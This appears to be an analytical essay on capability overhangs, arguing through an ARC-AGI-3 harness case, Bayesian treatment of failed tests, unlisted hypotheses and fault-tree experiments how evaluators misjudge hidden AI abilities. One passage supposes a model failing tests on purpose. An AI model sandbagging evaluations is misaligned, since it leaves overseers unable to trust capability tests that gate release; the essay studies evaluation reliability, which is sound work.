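# Calibration Under Unknown Unknowns: Estimating Capabilities That No One Has Measured

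## What an overhang is and why people are said to underestimate it

An AI system can often do more than its testers have seen it do. Researchers call the unseen part an overhang, and its size matters to anyone who uses test results to decide whether a system is safe to release or to judge how fast the field is moving. People can only estimate this size, and according to one argument from 2025, their estimates are too low. Whether they are depends partly on the systems and partly on how people judge what they have not seen, which psychologists and philosophers were studying well before language models existed.

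### One model, two scores

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize that compares a player's efficiency with that of people. The games are small two-dimensional puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examines 160 replays and reasoning traces to see how the models chose their moves, reports even lower scores for two earlier models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

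OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what the company's engineers found when they read their own traces. The model spent a long time on each move and made little progress, and at first it seemed not very capable. The engineers then examined the harness, the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and runs it through a task. This harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

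The engineers switched on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text as before. OpenAI puts the average human tester's score at 48%. The model also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

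OpenAI was testing its own product, on games that anyone can play, and it had an interest in the higher number. But ARC Prize has since decided to publish results from a harness of this kind alongside those from its standard one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* still defends the standard harness as a way to compare all companies' models on the same terms. It says that the interface supplies everything a player needs to solve the game, and that the model has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a general intelligence should manage under those conditions. The 13.3% score is therefore a sound basis for comparing models, but a poor measure of what the model can do.

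*Measured capability* is what a system did in a particular test with a particular set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% and 38.3% are two examples. *Capability* is what a system can do under the best use of stated tools, time and money, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a system to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between measured capability and what better elicitation of the same system would show. For GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness, the gap on the public games was at least 25 percentage points. It may be larger, since nobody has shown that those two settings are the best.

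The words "stated tools, time and money" are an important part of the definition. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, in a harness where it could write and run its own code, and treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help. Computing time also matters. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models keep improving when they get far more of it per task than they ever used in training, and he expects this to make testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. A test that stops at ten dollars a task does not establish an upper limit on what someone with a thousand dollars could get. Human help should be stated too, because if a prompt spells out the solution step by step, whoever wrote the prompt has done part of the model's work.

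*Overhang* has at least three current meanings. In the 2025 argument, it means the elicitation gap, which is capability that testers have not brought out. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses the word for the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* uses it for spare computing power, meaning the chips and the industry behind them that were already available before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

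Tools and chips can go unused without anyone misjudging what they can do. A subscriber who never opens the data-analysis feature leaves ability unused, but OpenAI knows that the feature works. In practice, the meanings of "overhang" overlap. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Overhang* that current models can do weeks of human work if people guide and harness them properly. This claim is partly about people not using the abilities available to them and partly about elicitation.

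### Calibration and unknown unknowns

Saying that someone's estimate of an overhang is "too low" is a claim about calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out to be true.

Suppose a model has failed ten tasks, and a colleague is about to retry them with a better harness. Beforehand, the evaluator gives the model a 20% chance of passing each task. Her probabilities match the frequency if two of the ten pass, but if five pass, she underestimated the hidden ability. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, measures her error as the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). With five passes her score is (5 × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.34, where 0 is perfect. If she had given every task 50%, she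 would have matched the frequency and scored 0.25, but without identifying which tasks the model was more likely to pass. A forecaster who gave 80% to five tasks and 20% to the other five, and then saw four of the first group and one of the second pass, would also match the frequencies and would score 0.16.

Ten tasks are a small sample, and their outcomes are probably not independent. If they were, and each task really had a 20% chance of passing, five or more would pass about 3% of the time, which would look bad for the evaluator. But one setting that discards the model's reasoning can make it fail all ten tasks, and one repair can undo those failures together, so her ten forecasts may hold little more information than one.

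What she should write down depends on what she knows she is missing. A *known unknown* is a relevant fact that the judge knows they don't know. If the evaluator knows that she has never run the model with a larger budget, she can at least put a range on what it would do. An *unknown unknown* is a relevant fact or possibility that the judge doesn't know they are missing. OpenAI's engineers faced one when the low scores came in. They wondered whether puzzle games were unusually hard for their models or whether something else was going on, but they had not yet thought of the possibility that the harness was discarding reasoning.

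People can't name their own current unknown unknowns, as the psychologist Smithson explains in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, drawing on a 1993 paper by the philosopher Ann Kerwin. One person can say of another, "She doesn't know that she doesn't know X," but nobody can sensibly say this of himself in the present tense, because naming X shows that he is aware of it. We therefore need other people to point out our particular blind spots, and Smithson recommends keeping company with people who know different things. A person can still say without contradiction, "There is something here I haven't thought of," and a probability for the unlisted possibilities is the probability that this vaguer statement is true.

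Smithson separates false convictions, things we wrongly believe we know, from things we are not aware of at all. For estimating hidden ability, it helps to divide unknown unknowns differently, by whether a prompt would bring the missing possibility to mind. An evaluator who is asked whether her harness keeps the model's reasoning between steps will check. OpenAI mentions that it had already found lost reasoning behind low scores on another public benchmark, so someone could have remembered to check for it.

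CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* recounts a discovery that two researchers made after the release of ChatGPT. When a user told the system to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered with a definition of "distribute". This is more a quirk than an ability, but it is a good example of something no question on an evaluator's list would have revealed. A checklist can catch the discarded reasoning, but for surprises like this one, an evaluator can only set aside some probability and find out later whether it was enough.

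### The 2025 argument

Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open-source models at the company Conjecture, made the case in *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, a short post published on the forum LessWrong on 23 September 2025.

Alfour starts with the history of GPT-3. When OpenAI released it, most of its now-known capabilities had not been discovered. People found these later by writing better prompts, building better software around the model and studying its internals. Alfour says his own work on open-source models followed the same pattern.

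This is hard to dispute for GPT-3. To extend it to the newest models, Alfour must also assume that developers move on before they have studied the models they already have. His reasoning is that they are racing, and work on the current model takes time from the next one. He contrasts them with an imagined company that starts on the next generation only once it is confident that it has got everything it can out of the last. The assumption is plausible, but the race also gives people a reason to get more out of each new model, and Alfour himself observes that the newest models receive far more of that work than GPT-3 or Llama 2. Some readers replied that the gap was small or had stopped growing. Alfour answered that it had grown on some axes and shrunk on others, but that the main point was that "it is there and consistently under-estimated".

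Red lines, capability tests and developers' scaling policies tie action to a measured level of ability. Alfour objects that they work only if there is no large overhang. Otherwise, by the time a test shows that a model has crossed the line, its real ability may be far beyond it. If the line were 30% on the puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would put it well below the line in one harness and above it in the other, with no change to the model. Safety policies don't set lines on puzzle games, but the same reasoning applies to a test of hacking.

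CFG, a European think tank, has a related worry about regimes that rely on such tests, and cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. A single lie in a hundred trials is strong evidence that a model can lie, but a hundred trials without one show only that it didn't lie in those situations. CFG compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are.

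A developer can respond by drawing the line lower to leave a margin. An overhang then does harm only if it is larger than the margin. But a developer that underestimates overhangs will choose too small a margin, so the argument depends heavily on its last step, which is about psychology.

Alfour writes that people find it hard to reason about unknowns in a calibrated way and tend to assume that the unknowns do not exist. He thinks they will therefore underestimate overhangs. He bases this on his personal experience of how people behave. He adds that the ignorance might last, because research into hidden abilities is also research into making models more capable, so people who worry about AI have reason to avoid such work. The world may then notice the overhang only after a pause in development.

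One exchange under the post shows how hard it is to argue about the size of the gap. A reader asked for an example of something useful that current models could do but that nobody was getting them to do. Alfour listed methods (better prompts, fine-tuning, interpretability, scaffolding, sampling) and said that failing to think of examples was not informative, because in three years people would know much better what to do with today's models. He made an exception for people who had tried to get more out of models, or followed others' attempts, and seen those attempts fail. He has a point, since being unable to name a possibility hardly shows that none exists. But he could have given the same answer whether the gap was enormous or almost zero, so it doesn't help estimate the gap's size.

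He also says that evaluators will overrate a system's safety unless they are better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years. If the "stated tools" are today's, this standard is much more demanding than the definition of capability above. Which standard fits depends on the decision being made. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can test it again when a new technique appears, and withdraw it if necessary. But once other people have downloaded the model's weights, they can use every later technique on it too.

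### Three claims that need different evidence

"People underestimate overhangs" contains three claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

One claim is that a gap exists. Testing a single model in two set-ups is enough to show this, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an example, at least on one benchmark. If we also count techniques developed over the next ten years, some gap is close to certain. The open questions are how large the gap is, on which tasks it appears, and what closing it would take.

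Another claim is that observers underestimate the gap. The puzzle games can't confirm this, because a test would need a record of what observers believed before the better result came in. If anything, the case suggests the opposite. OpenAI's engineers were puzzled by the low score because they already thought the model was more capable than that. By their account, it had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. Leaderboard readers may have taken the score at face value, but OpenAI reports no forecasts from them.

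Asking them now would not be enough. Smithson describes experiments from the 1970s in which Baruch Fischhoff and other psychologists asked people to estimate how likely various political events were, and later to recall their estimates. When an event had happened, people tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. An evaluator who looks back on a tripled score may well remember half expecting it, and the researcher would then miss her original underestimate.

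The last claim is that evaluators generally underestimate capabilities. Supporting it requires a set of cases that nobody picked for being surprising. People are more likely to publish a tripled score than an afternoon of prompt-writing that gained nothing, so published examples would lean towards large gaps even if evaluators were right on average. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the testing organisation METR that the abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. That doesn't show that evaluators underestimate them, because a poor measurement can be too high as easily as too low.

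Some people think overestimating models is the more common error. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that well-known benchmarks and forecasts make models look far more capable than they are at real work, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark. He and Alfour could both be right, because a model can score below its best on a benchmark and that score can still overstate how well it does messy, real work.

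One might cite Cotra (2026) against Naam. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she writes that by 5 March she found the software engineering predictions she had made for the year on 14 January much too conservative. But she was predicting what models would score by the end of the year, including models not yet released. Someone can be too cautious about those scores and still overestimate the undiscovered capabilities of current models.

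## What probability theory says about failed tests and unlisted possibilities

Claiming that an evaluator underestimated a hidden ability requires a standard for what the evaluator should have believed. Probability theory provides most of that standard for a single failed test.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of server. Before the test, she assigns probability p to the model having this capability. The test's *detection probability*, d, is the chance that the model would pass if it had the capability. Assume that a model without the capability never passes.

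A failure can then come about in two ways. With probability p(1 − d), the model has the capability and the test misses it. With probability 1 − p, the model lacks the capability and is bound to fail. Together these make the probability of a failure 1 − pd. To get the probability that a model has the capability even though it failed, divide the probability of a miss by this total:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

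Let p be 50%, and suppose that 100 of 200 models have the capability. A test with d = 0.9 misses 10 of those 100. The 100 models without the capability also fail, so 10 of the 110 models that fail, or about 9%, have the capability. If d is only 0.3, the test misses 70, and 70 of the 170 models that fail, or about 41%, have it. An evaluator who mistakes the weak test for the strong one can do the arithmetic correctly and still report 9% instead of 41%.

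Her conclusion also depends on how sure she was before the test. If she was 90% sure of the capability, she should still be 47% sure of it after a failure on the strong test. OpenAI's engineers were in roughly this position with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was reasonable for them to suspect the test.

The detection probability, d, is usually hard to know. It depends partly on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will fail ten in a row about 60% of the time, so d is about 0.4 for a test of ten attempts. But this assumes that the prompt, tools and budget let the model reach its 5% success rate, and an evaluator can't determine whether they do from the number of attempts.

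Real tests also have false positives, because a model may have seen the answer in training or a faulty scorer may accept a wrong one. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the general formula, using tests for a drug's toxicity as its example. False positives have little effect on the estimate after a failed test. If 5% of models without the capability pass anyway, the 9% above becomes 9.5%. They matter more after a pass, because one pass would otherwise prove that a model has the capability. In this example, about 5% of passes would come from models that lack it.

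### Ten failures from one harness

An evaluator who doubts her test will naturally run more tests. This helps less than it seems to if they all share a weakness.

Suppose the evaluator doesn't know how good her harness is. She thinks d, the chance that a capable model passes a test, is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, and is the same for all ten of her tests. After one failure, she can use the average, 0.5, and the probability of the capability falls from 50% to 33%. After ten failures, she has to consider the two values of d separately, which gives a probability of about 15%. Using the average would treat the tests as independent, each with d = 0.5. A capable model would then fail all ten about once in a thousand times, and the probability of the capability would come out far too low, at about 0.1%.

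The right calculation treats the two values of d separately. If d is 0.9, a capable model almost never fails ten times in a row. If d is 0.1, it does so with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The average of the two is about 17.4%, so the probability that the model is capable is 0.174 / 1.174, or about 15%, roughly 150 times the result of using the average d of 0.5.

This table gives the probability that the capability is present after a run of failures, starting from 50%:

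| Failures in a row | Independent tests, d = 0.5 | Same d for all tests, 0.9 or 0.1 | Same d for all tests, 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 29% | 33% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 15% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 6% | 33% |

In the last column, the harness either always brings out the capability or never does, perhaps because it deletes something the model needs, so further runs after the first failure give the evaluator no new information.

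When tests share an unknown d, someone who treats them as independent may estimate the remaining probability too low, but never too high. This is because (1 − d)ⁿ is convex in d, so its average over the possible values of d is at least (1 − average d)ⁿ. This is a mathematical reason to expect some underestimates, though only from people who reason this way.

Tests can also provide stronger evidence together than they would if they were independent. Suppose two tests each have d = 0.5, but one catches exactly the capable models that the other misses. Failing both then rules the capability out, whereas assuming independence would leave a 20% probability that the model has it. An evaluator who changes the prompt, the tools and the budget between tests is trying to catch capable models that the earlier tests missed.

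Changing the test design usually lowers the probability more than repeating the same test. After the ten failures that left it at about 15%, an eleventh failure in the same harness would lower it only from 14.8% to 13.6%. A failure on one new test with d = 0.9 and unrelated flaws would lower it to 1.7%.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A failed search is evidence of absence whenever the search could have succeeded, though how much evidence remains an open question. By the failed-test formula, if d is above zero and p is neither 0 nor 1, the probability after a failed search is always lower than p. The popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore right only when d is zero or p is already 0 or 1. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) quotes Donald Rumsfeld using the saying about weapons inspections in Iraq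 and discusses the astronomer Carl Sagan's use of it about intelligent life on other planets.

Stephens gives three conditions for a failed search to count as evidence against a hypothesis. The searcher must not already be certain, the thing she looks for must be more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true, and she must take account of everything else she knows. In his example, finding no bear tracks in the snow outside a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, unless a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is also staying there. An evaluator who suspects that a model is failing on purpose has the same problem. If nobody goes outside to look, not having seen tracks isn't evidence that no bear has visited. Likewise, "nobody has seen the model do this" is evidence only if somebody tried to get the model to do it.

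The saying is good advice when d is small, as it often is in medicine. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with an older treatment for bleeding veins. It had 100 patients, although the reported calculation called for 1,800. If the difference that doctors cared about had been real, the trial would have had only a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result (d = 0.05). With d that small, a negative result lowers a 50% probability that the difference is real to 49%. Even that drop is too large, because by the usual convention a trial also has about a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. The negative result was therefore about as likely whether or not the difference was real, yet the researchers concluded that the two treatments were equally effective.

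Small trials were common. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials without clear differences, published in a leading medical journal in 1978–79. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Small trials can delay the use of effective treatments, as happened with streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials of such drugs found a significant effect, but the combined data showed 22% fewer deaths. Combining the trials worked because many of the failures were due to chance. It would not have worked if every trial had used a useless dose, the medical equivalent of a harness that discards the model's reasoning.

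In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), Altman and Bland advise readers to look at the range of effects that a null result leaves open. Their example is a trial whose investigators concluded that removing children's adenoids does not prevent ear infections, although its 95% confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk. The same reasoning applies to a failed capability test, which may rule out a 50% success rate but provide almost no evidence against a 2% success rate.

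Logic textbooks often list the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, think the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Their strength depends partly on how complete the search was. Hahn and colleagues point out that if a timetable doesn't mention Hatfield, a passenger can safely infer that the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable is supposed to list every stop. They also imagine someone organising a staff picnic who reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If nobody has replied, the report is no evidence that Smith is coming. Confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies, reaching certainty when everyone has replied.

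In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer raises an objection from the study of the distant past. Researchers there treat missing evidence as significant even when they had little hope of finding any, and Brewer thinks they are justified because this lets them investigate the auxiliary hypotheses around their main one. This is a weak objection to the formula, since a search with a small d still lowers the probability a little, but it is better as advice about what to do next. Every capability test has the auxiliary hypothesis that the harness works, and OpenAI found its two settings by checking that hypothesis.

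### Possibilities that nobody has listed

Nobody can list every reason why a model might have failed a test. This causes trouble for Bayesian reasoning, in which the probabilities of all the possibilities have to add up to one. Barnard argued in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) that we can never list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. The paper reprints remarks he made in a discussion with the statistician L. J. Savage, published in 1962.

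The usual remedy for an incomplete list of hypotheses is to add one more, "none of the above", which the philosopher Abner Shimony named the *catch-all* in 1970. It covers every unlisted possibility and gets whatever probability the others leave, so the list is complete by definition. But updating on new evidence with Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood for each hypothesis, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The catch-all's likelihood would be the average of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses it contains, weighted by how probable each one is, so calculating it would require knowing what those hypotheses are.

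Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, uses the astronomy of Galileo's time to explain the difficulty. Nobody had seen the nearer stars shift against the more distant ones over the year. Ptolemy's theory predicted no shift, but Copernicus's predicted one, so its supporters had to say that the stars were too far away for anyone to see it. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth, predicted no shift and also fitted the phases of Venus, which Ptolemy's did not. Salmon calls the question of how likely the missing shift was on a theory nobody had thought of yet "utterly intractable", because to answer it we would have to predict the future history of science.

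He avoids the problem by only comparing theories with one another. Dividing the formula for one theory by the formula for another cancels the catch-all terms and leaves a ratio that depends only on those two theories' priors and likelihoods. That ratio is enough to choose between rivals, but not to decide whether a model is safe to release. An evaluator may know that "the model lacks the ability" is three times as probable as "the prompt was bad", but the probabilities could be 75% and 25% with nothing left over, or 30% and 10% with 60% for other explanations.

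Even a small probability reserved for unlisted possibilities can matter a lot. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, imagine a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and checks each for salmonella with a test strip. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five strips come out positive. If she began with equal odds and considered only those two kinds of kitchen, she would now be more than 99.9999% sure that this one was careless. Then she realises that the strips may be contaminated, in which case all five were bound to be positive. If she would have given contamination a probability of one in a thousand before the meal, its probability is now about 86%.

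Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, warn that a Bayesian who leaves out implausible alternatives to a theory may estimate the prior probability that the theory is false quite accurately and still badly misjudge how probable the evidence would be if it were false.

Nobody can calculate the likelihood of a result under the catch-all, but it can't be more than 1, which limits how much the catch-all's probability can grow. Suppose an evaluator reserves 5% for the catch-all. If the result had an average probability of 50% under her listed possibilities, the catch-all can rise to at most 9.5%. If that average was one in a thousand, the catch-all could rise to 98%. An evaluator should therefore look hardest for unlisted explanations when a result surprises her. A weak model's failure on a hard task is expected, so it gives her little reason to raise the catch-all's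 probability, whatever it was before.

Philosophers disagree about whether the catch-all should have a probability at all. Shimony recommended leaving it without one, as Wenmackers and Romeijn report. The philosopher of science John Earman described probability for new theories as "shaven off" from a reserve, leaving the older theories undisturbed, but he was not satisfied with this, partly because later theories would get ever smaller shares. If each new theory takes half of what remains of a 10% reserve, the first gets 5% and the fourth about 0.6%, only because it arrived later. He also doubted that shaving describes what happens in a scientific revolution. Wenmackers and Romeijn use a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. This reflects how little anyone knows, but a set wide enough to be safe may be too wide to help with a decision.

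### Stanford's argument from history

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history that scientists regularly miss serious possibilities. They often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, which is reliable only if they considered every serious rival. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem, who had already asked whether anyone could dare to say that no other hypothesis was imaginable. Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) documents repeated cases in which scientists failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, though the evidence of the day supported those theories about as well as the ones they held. Today's scientists are probably in the same position. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, a paper critical of Stanford, quotes his view that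 human cognitive faculties are not well suited to exhausting such spaces of possibilities.

The nineteenth-century dispute about light, which Salmon recounts for a different purpose, fits the pattern. In the 1830s David Brewster still defended the theory that light consists of particles, although most of his colleagues had adopted the wave theory. He could not explain some effects of diffraction, while they could not explain why a gas absorbs light of one wavelength but transmits light of almost the same wavelength. Neither theory could overcome its difficulties, and nobody could have listed the quantum theory that physicists adopted in the next century. Anyone who divided all their probability between particles and waves would have been miscalibrated, whatever the split.

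One reply is that scientists can miss an alternative and still be right about a great deal. The wave theorists were wrong about the aether, the substance they thought filled space and carried light, but physicists still use their mathematics of diffraction. On this view, we should trust the parts of a theory that produce its predictions and be more cautious about the rest. I have no objection to this reply as far as it goes, but it needs a way to tell which parts will last before the next theory arrives.

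Mizrahi argues in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford’s New Induction over the History of Science* that the induction commits its supporters to an absurd conclusion about what they should not believe. Arguments from past oversights do extend easily to other subjects. Philosophers have often overlooked serious objections to their own theories, so by similar reasoning Stanford should expect that he has overlooked one to his.

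The main difficulty in applying Stanford's historical record to AI testing is that it comes from fundamental science, where an alternative may take a century to appear. A test harness fails for more ordinary reasons, which engineers can look for in the logs. His cases don't show how often testers miss something. Unlisted possibilities also don't always imply hidden ability. An evaluator who never considered leaked answers will overestimate a model's capability when it passes.

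### When a new possibility comes to mind

When someone thinks of the missing possibility, they have to give it a probability and reduce the total assigned to the others by the same amount. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) notes that ordinary Bayesian updating has no step for this, because it treats all learning as revising probabilities a person already has.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for revising beliefs when the set of possibilities grows. They later described it as keeping the relative likelihoods of the original events intact. Suppose an evaluator explains a failure by lack of ability (60%), a bad prompt (30%) or too small a budget (10%). A colleague then suggests the harness as a possible cause, and the evaluator gives it 20%. The other three shrink in proportion to 48%, 24% and 8%, so lack of ability is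 still twice as probable as a bad prompt. This reverses ordinary updating, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest. Wenmackers and Romeijn have a similar rule for people who keep a catch-all hypothesis. It splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a new catch-all, and also preserves the ratios among the hypotheses already listed.

The rule is attractive because a new idea often has no bearing on how the old ones compare, though sometimes it does. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2018) generalises the original result to allow for discoveries that rule out something a person had thought possible.

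The ten failed tests show a more worrying exception. The evaluator who treated them as independent, with d = 0.5, ended at a 0.1% probability that the model is capable, or odds of about 1 to 1,000. A colleague then asks whether the harness deletes the model's reasoning, which would make any model fail all ten tests. Setting aside the test results, she puts the chance of this at 10%, whether or not the model is capable. The probability that a capable model would fail all ten is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 10%. The probability that this model is capable rises to about 9%, or odds of about 1 to 10, without any new test result. If she had kept the ratio between "capable" and "not capable" fixed, she would have kept the mistaken odds of 1 to 1,000.

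In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask how far the Bayesian habit of leaving unaffected beliefs alone can extend to new concepts. According to the summary of a talk for a seminar at Stockholm University, they argue that the fixed-ratio rule is not appropriate in general and that the arguments for it are not compelling, and they defend a more restricted principle. In the evaluator's case, a sensible restriction would be to keep a ratio fixed only if the new possibility is irrelevant to it. A faulty harness is relevant to whether ten failures show a lack of ability.

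In response to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, Roussos separates two steps that the rule combines. A person first revises her set of possibilities, and only then extends her probabilities to the new set. Here, the evaluator would first split each of "capable" and "not capable" by whether the harness works. The old odds of 1 to 1,000 still hold between the two cases with a working harness, but not between "capable" and "not capable" overall, because each of these now includes a case she had never considered.

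Evaluators would do better to expect such surprises. Grant and Quiggin (2013) show in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* that in standard logical models of belief and awareness, a person can't even believe that there are propositions she is unaware of. They argue that she can still find inductive support for this belief in her own past experience and in other people's limited awareness. An evaluator may remember that five low scores out of twenty had a cause she had not thought of. She may also notice that each of her colleagues misses things that are obvious to her, and conclude that she probably misses things too.

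Both inductions depend on an unbiased record. The evaluator never counts the hidden causes that nobody found, which biases her estimate downward. She may also remember the dramatic discoveries and forget the times she looked for a fault that wasn't there, which biases it upward.

### How large a reserve

None of these theories determines how much probability to reserve for unlisted possibilities, and the amount matters more as tests accumulate. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the capability is present, and let q be the probability that some shared flaw makes a whole series of tests unable to detect it. However many tests then fail to find the capability, the probability that it is present can't fall below pq / (pq + 1 − p). If p is 50%, this floor is about 1% when q is 1%, about 9% when q is 10%, and about 23% when q is 30%. After a few dozen failures, the evaluator's estimate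 therefore depends almost entirely on her guess about q, and all three guesses are equally consistent with the laws of probability.

The theory does count against a reserve of exactly zero. A possibility that starts with zero probability can't gain any from evidence, which is why the statistician Dennis Lindley wanted to keep probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. If Alfour is right that people tend to assume unknowns do not exist, they are breaking this rule. Karni and Vierø (2016) show how a person's choices can reveal how likely she thinks she is to discover something she can't yet imagine. For example, the amount she would pay for protection against surprises could reveal the size of her reserve, though not whether that size is right.

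Reserving more probability for what a test may have missed doesn't always improve a forecast. If 5 of 100 models that failed a test have the capability, an evaluator who gives every model a 30% chance of having it gets a Brier score of 0.11, while one who gives every model 0% gets 0.05 (lower is better). If 30 of the 100 have it, the first evaluator scores 0.21 and the second 0.30. Which forecast is better therefore depends on how often models that fail the test have the capability. Methods such as the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate can bound or estimate the probability of outcomes a sample has not shown, given assumptions about how the sample was drawn. Experiments are needed to find out whether people reserve too little probability for unlisted possibilities in practice.

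## Experiments on possibilities left off a list

In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) measured how much people allow for causes missing from a list of reasons a car won't start. Their list was a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Each listed specific causes; the battery branch, for example, included lights left on. A seventh branch was labeled "All Other Problems".

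*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces the instructions and results. Students imagined 100 trips delayed because the car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays were due to each branch of a tree of possible causes. The full tree was shown to 93 students, while 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All of them read that the major categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

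Students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0 delays to starting, ignition and mischief together, and 7.8 to "all other problems". Without those three branches, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8, but students who saw that shorter tree estimated 14.0. Without the battery, fuel and engine branches, it should have risen to 61.1, but students estimated 22.7.

The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The second group put "all other problems" at 21.5, when it should have been 44.1.

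Even these rises overstate people's sensitivity to the omissions. The estimates had to add up to 100, so "all other problems" would have risen even for someone who had completely forgotten the missing branches. That person's answer can be found by scaling up the remaining full-tree figures until they total 100, which for the first group of students gives 7.8 / 61.1, or 12.8%.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | If people forgot the missing branches | Actual answer | If people allowed for them fully |
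|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students answered almost exactly as if starting, ignition and mischief problems did not exist. They put the battery at 43.2%, the same as the scaled-up figure. This closely matches Alfour's description of people who assume that unknowns do not exist.

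The mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to allow fully for the missing branches, while the two groups of students made 4% and 14% of it. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, although the groups were too small to show precisely how much better the mechanics did. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later paper on "pruning bias", also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't allow fully for the omissions.

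A second study by Fischhoff's group replicated the result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. The missing branches therefore affected their estimate of the overall probability of failure as well as how they divided it among the branches.

These experiments compared people's answers with other people's answers, not with repair records. The results show that people's estimates depend on which causes are listed, and that the groups' average answers can't all be right. They don't show that 46.8% was correct, since students who saw the full tree may have overestimated ignition faults simply because the tree had a branch for them.

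### Trust, ambiguity or memory

The students may have had a good reason for their low figures. The instructions described the named branches as "major deficiencies", so someone who trusted the person who drew the tree could sensibly conclude that whatever was missing was minor. If this explains the result, the result matters less for an evaluator who writes her own list of reasons why a test might have failed, because she isn't relying on anyone else's choice of what to include.

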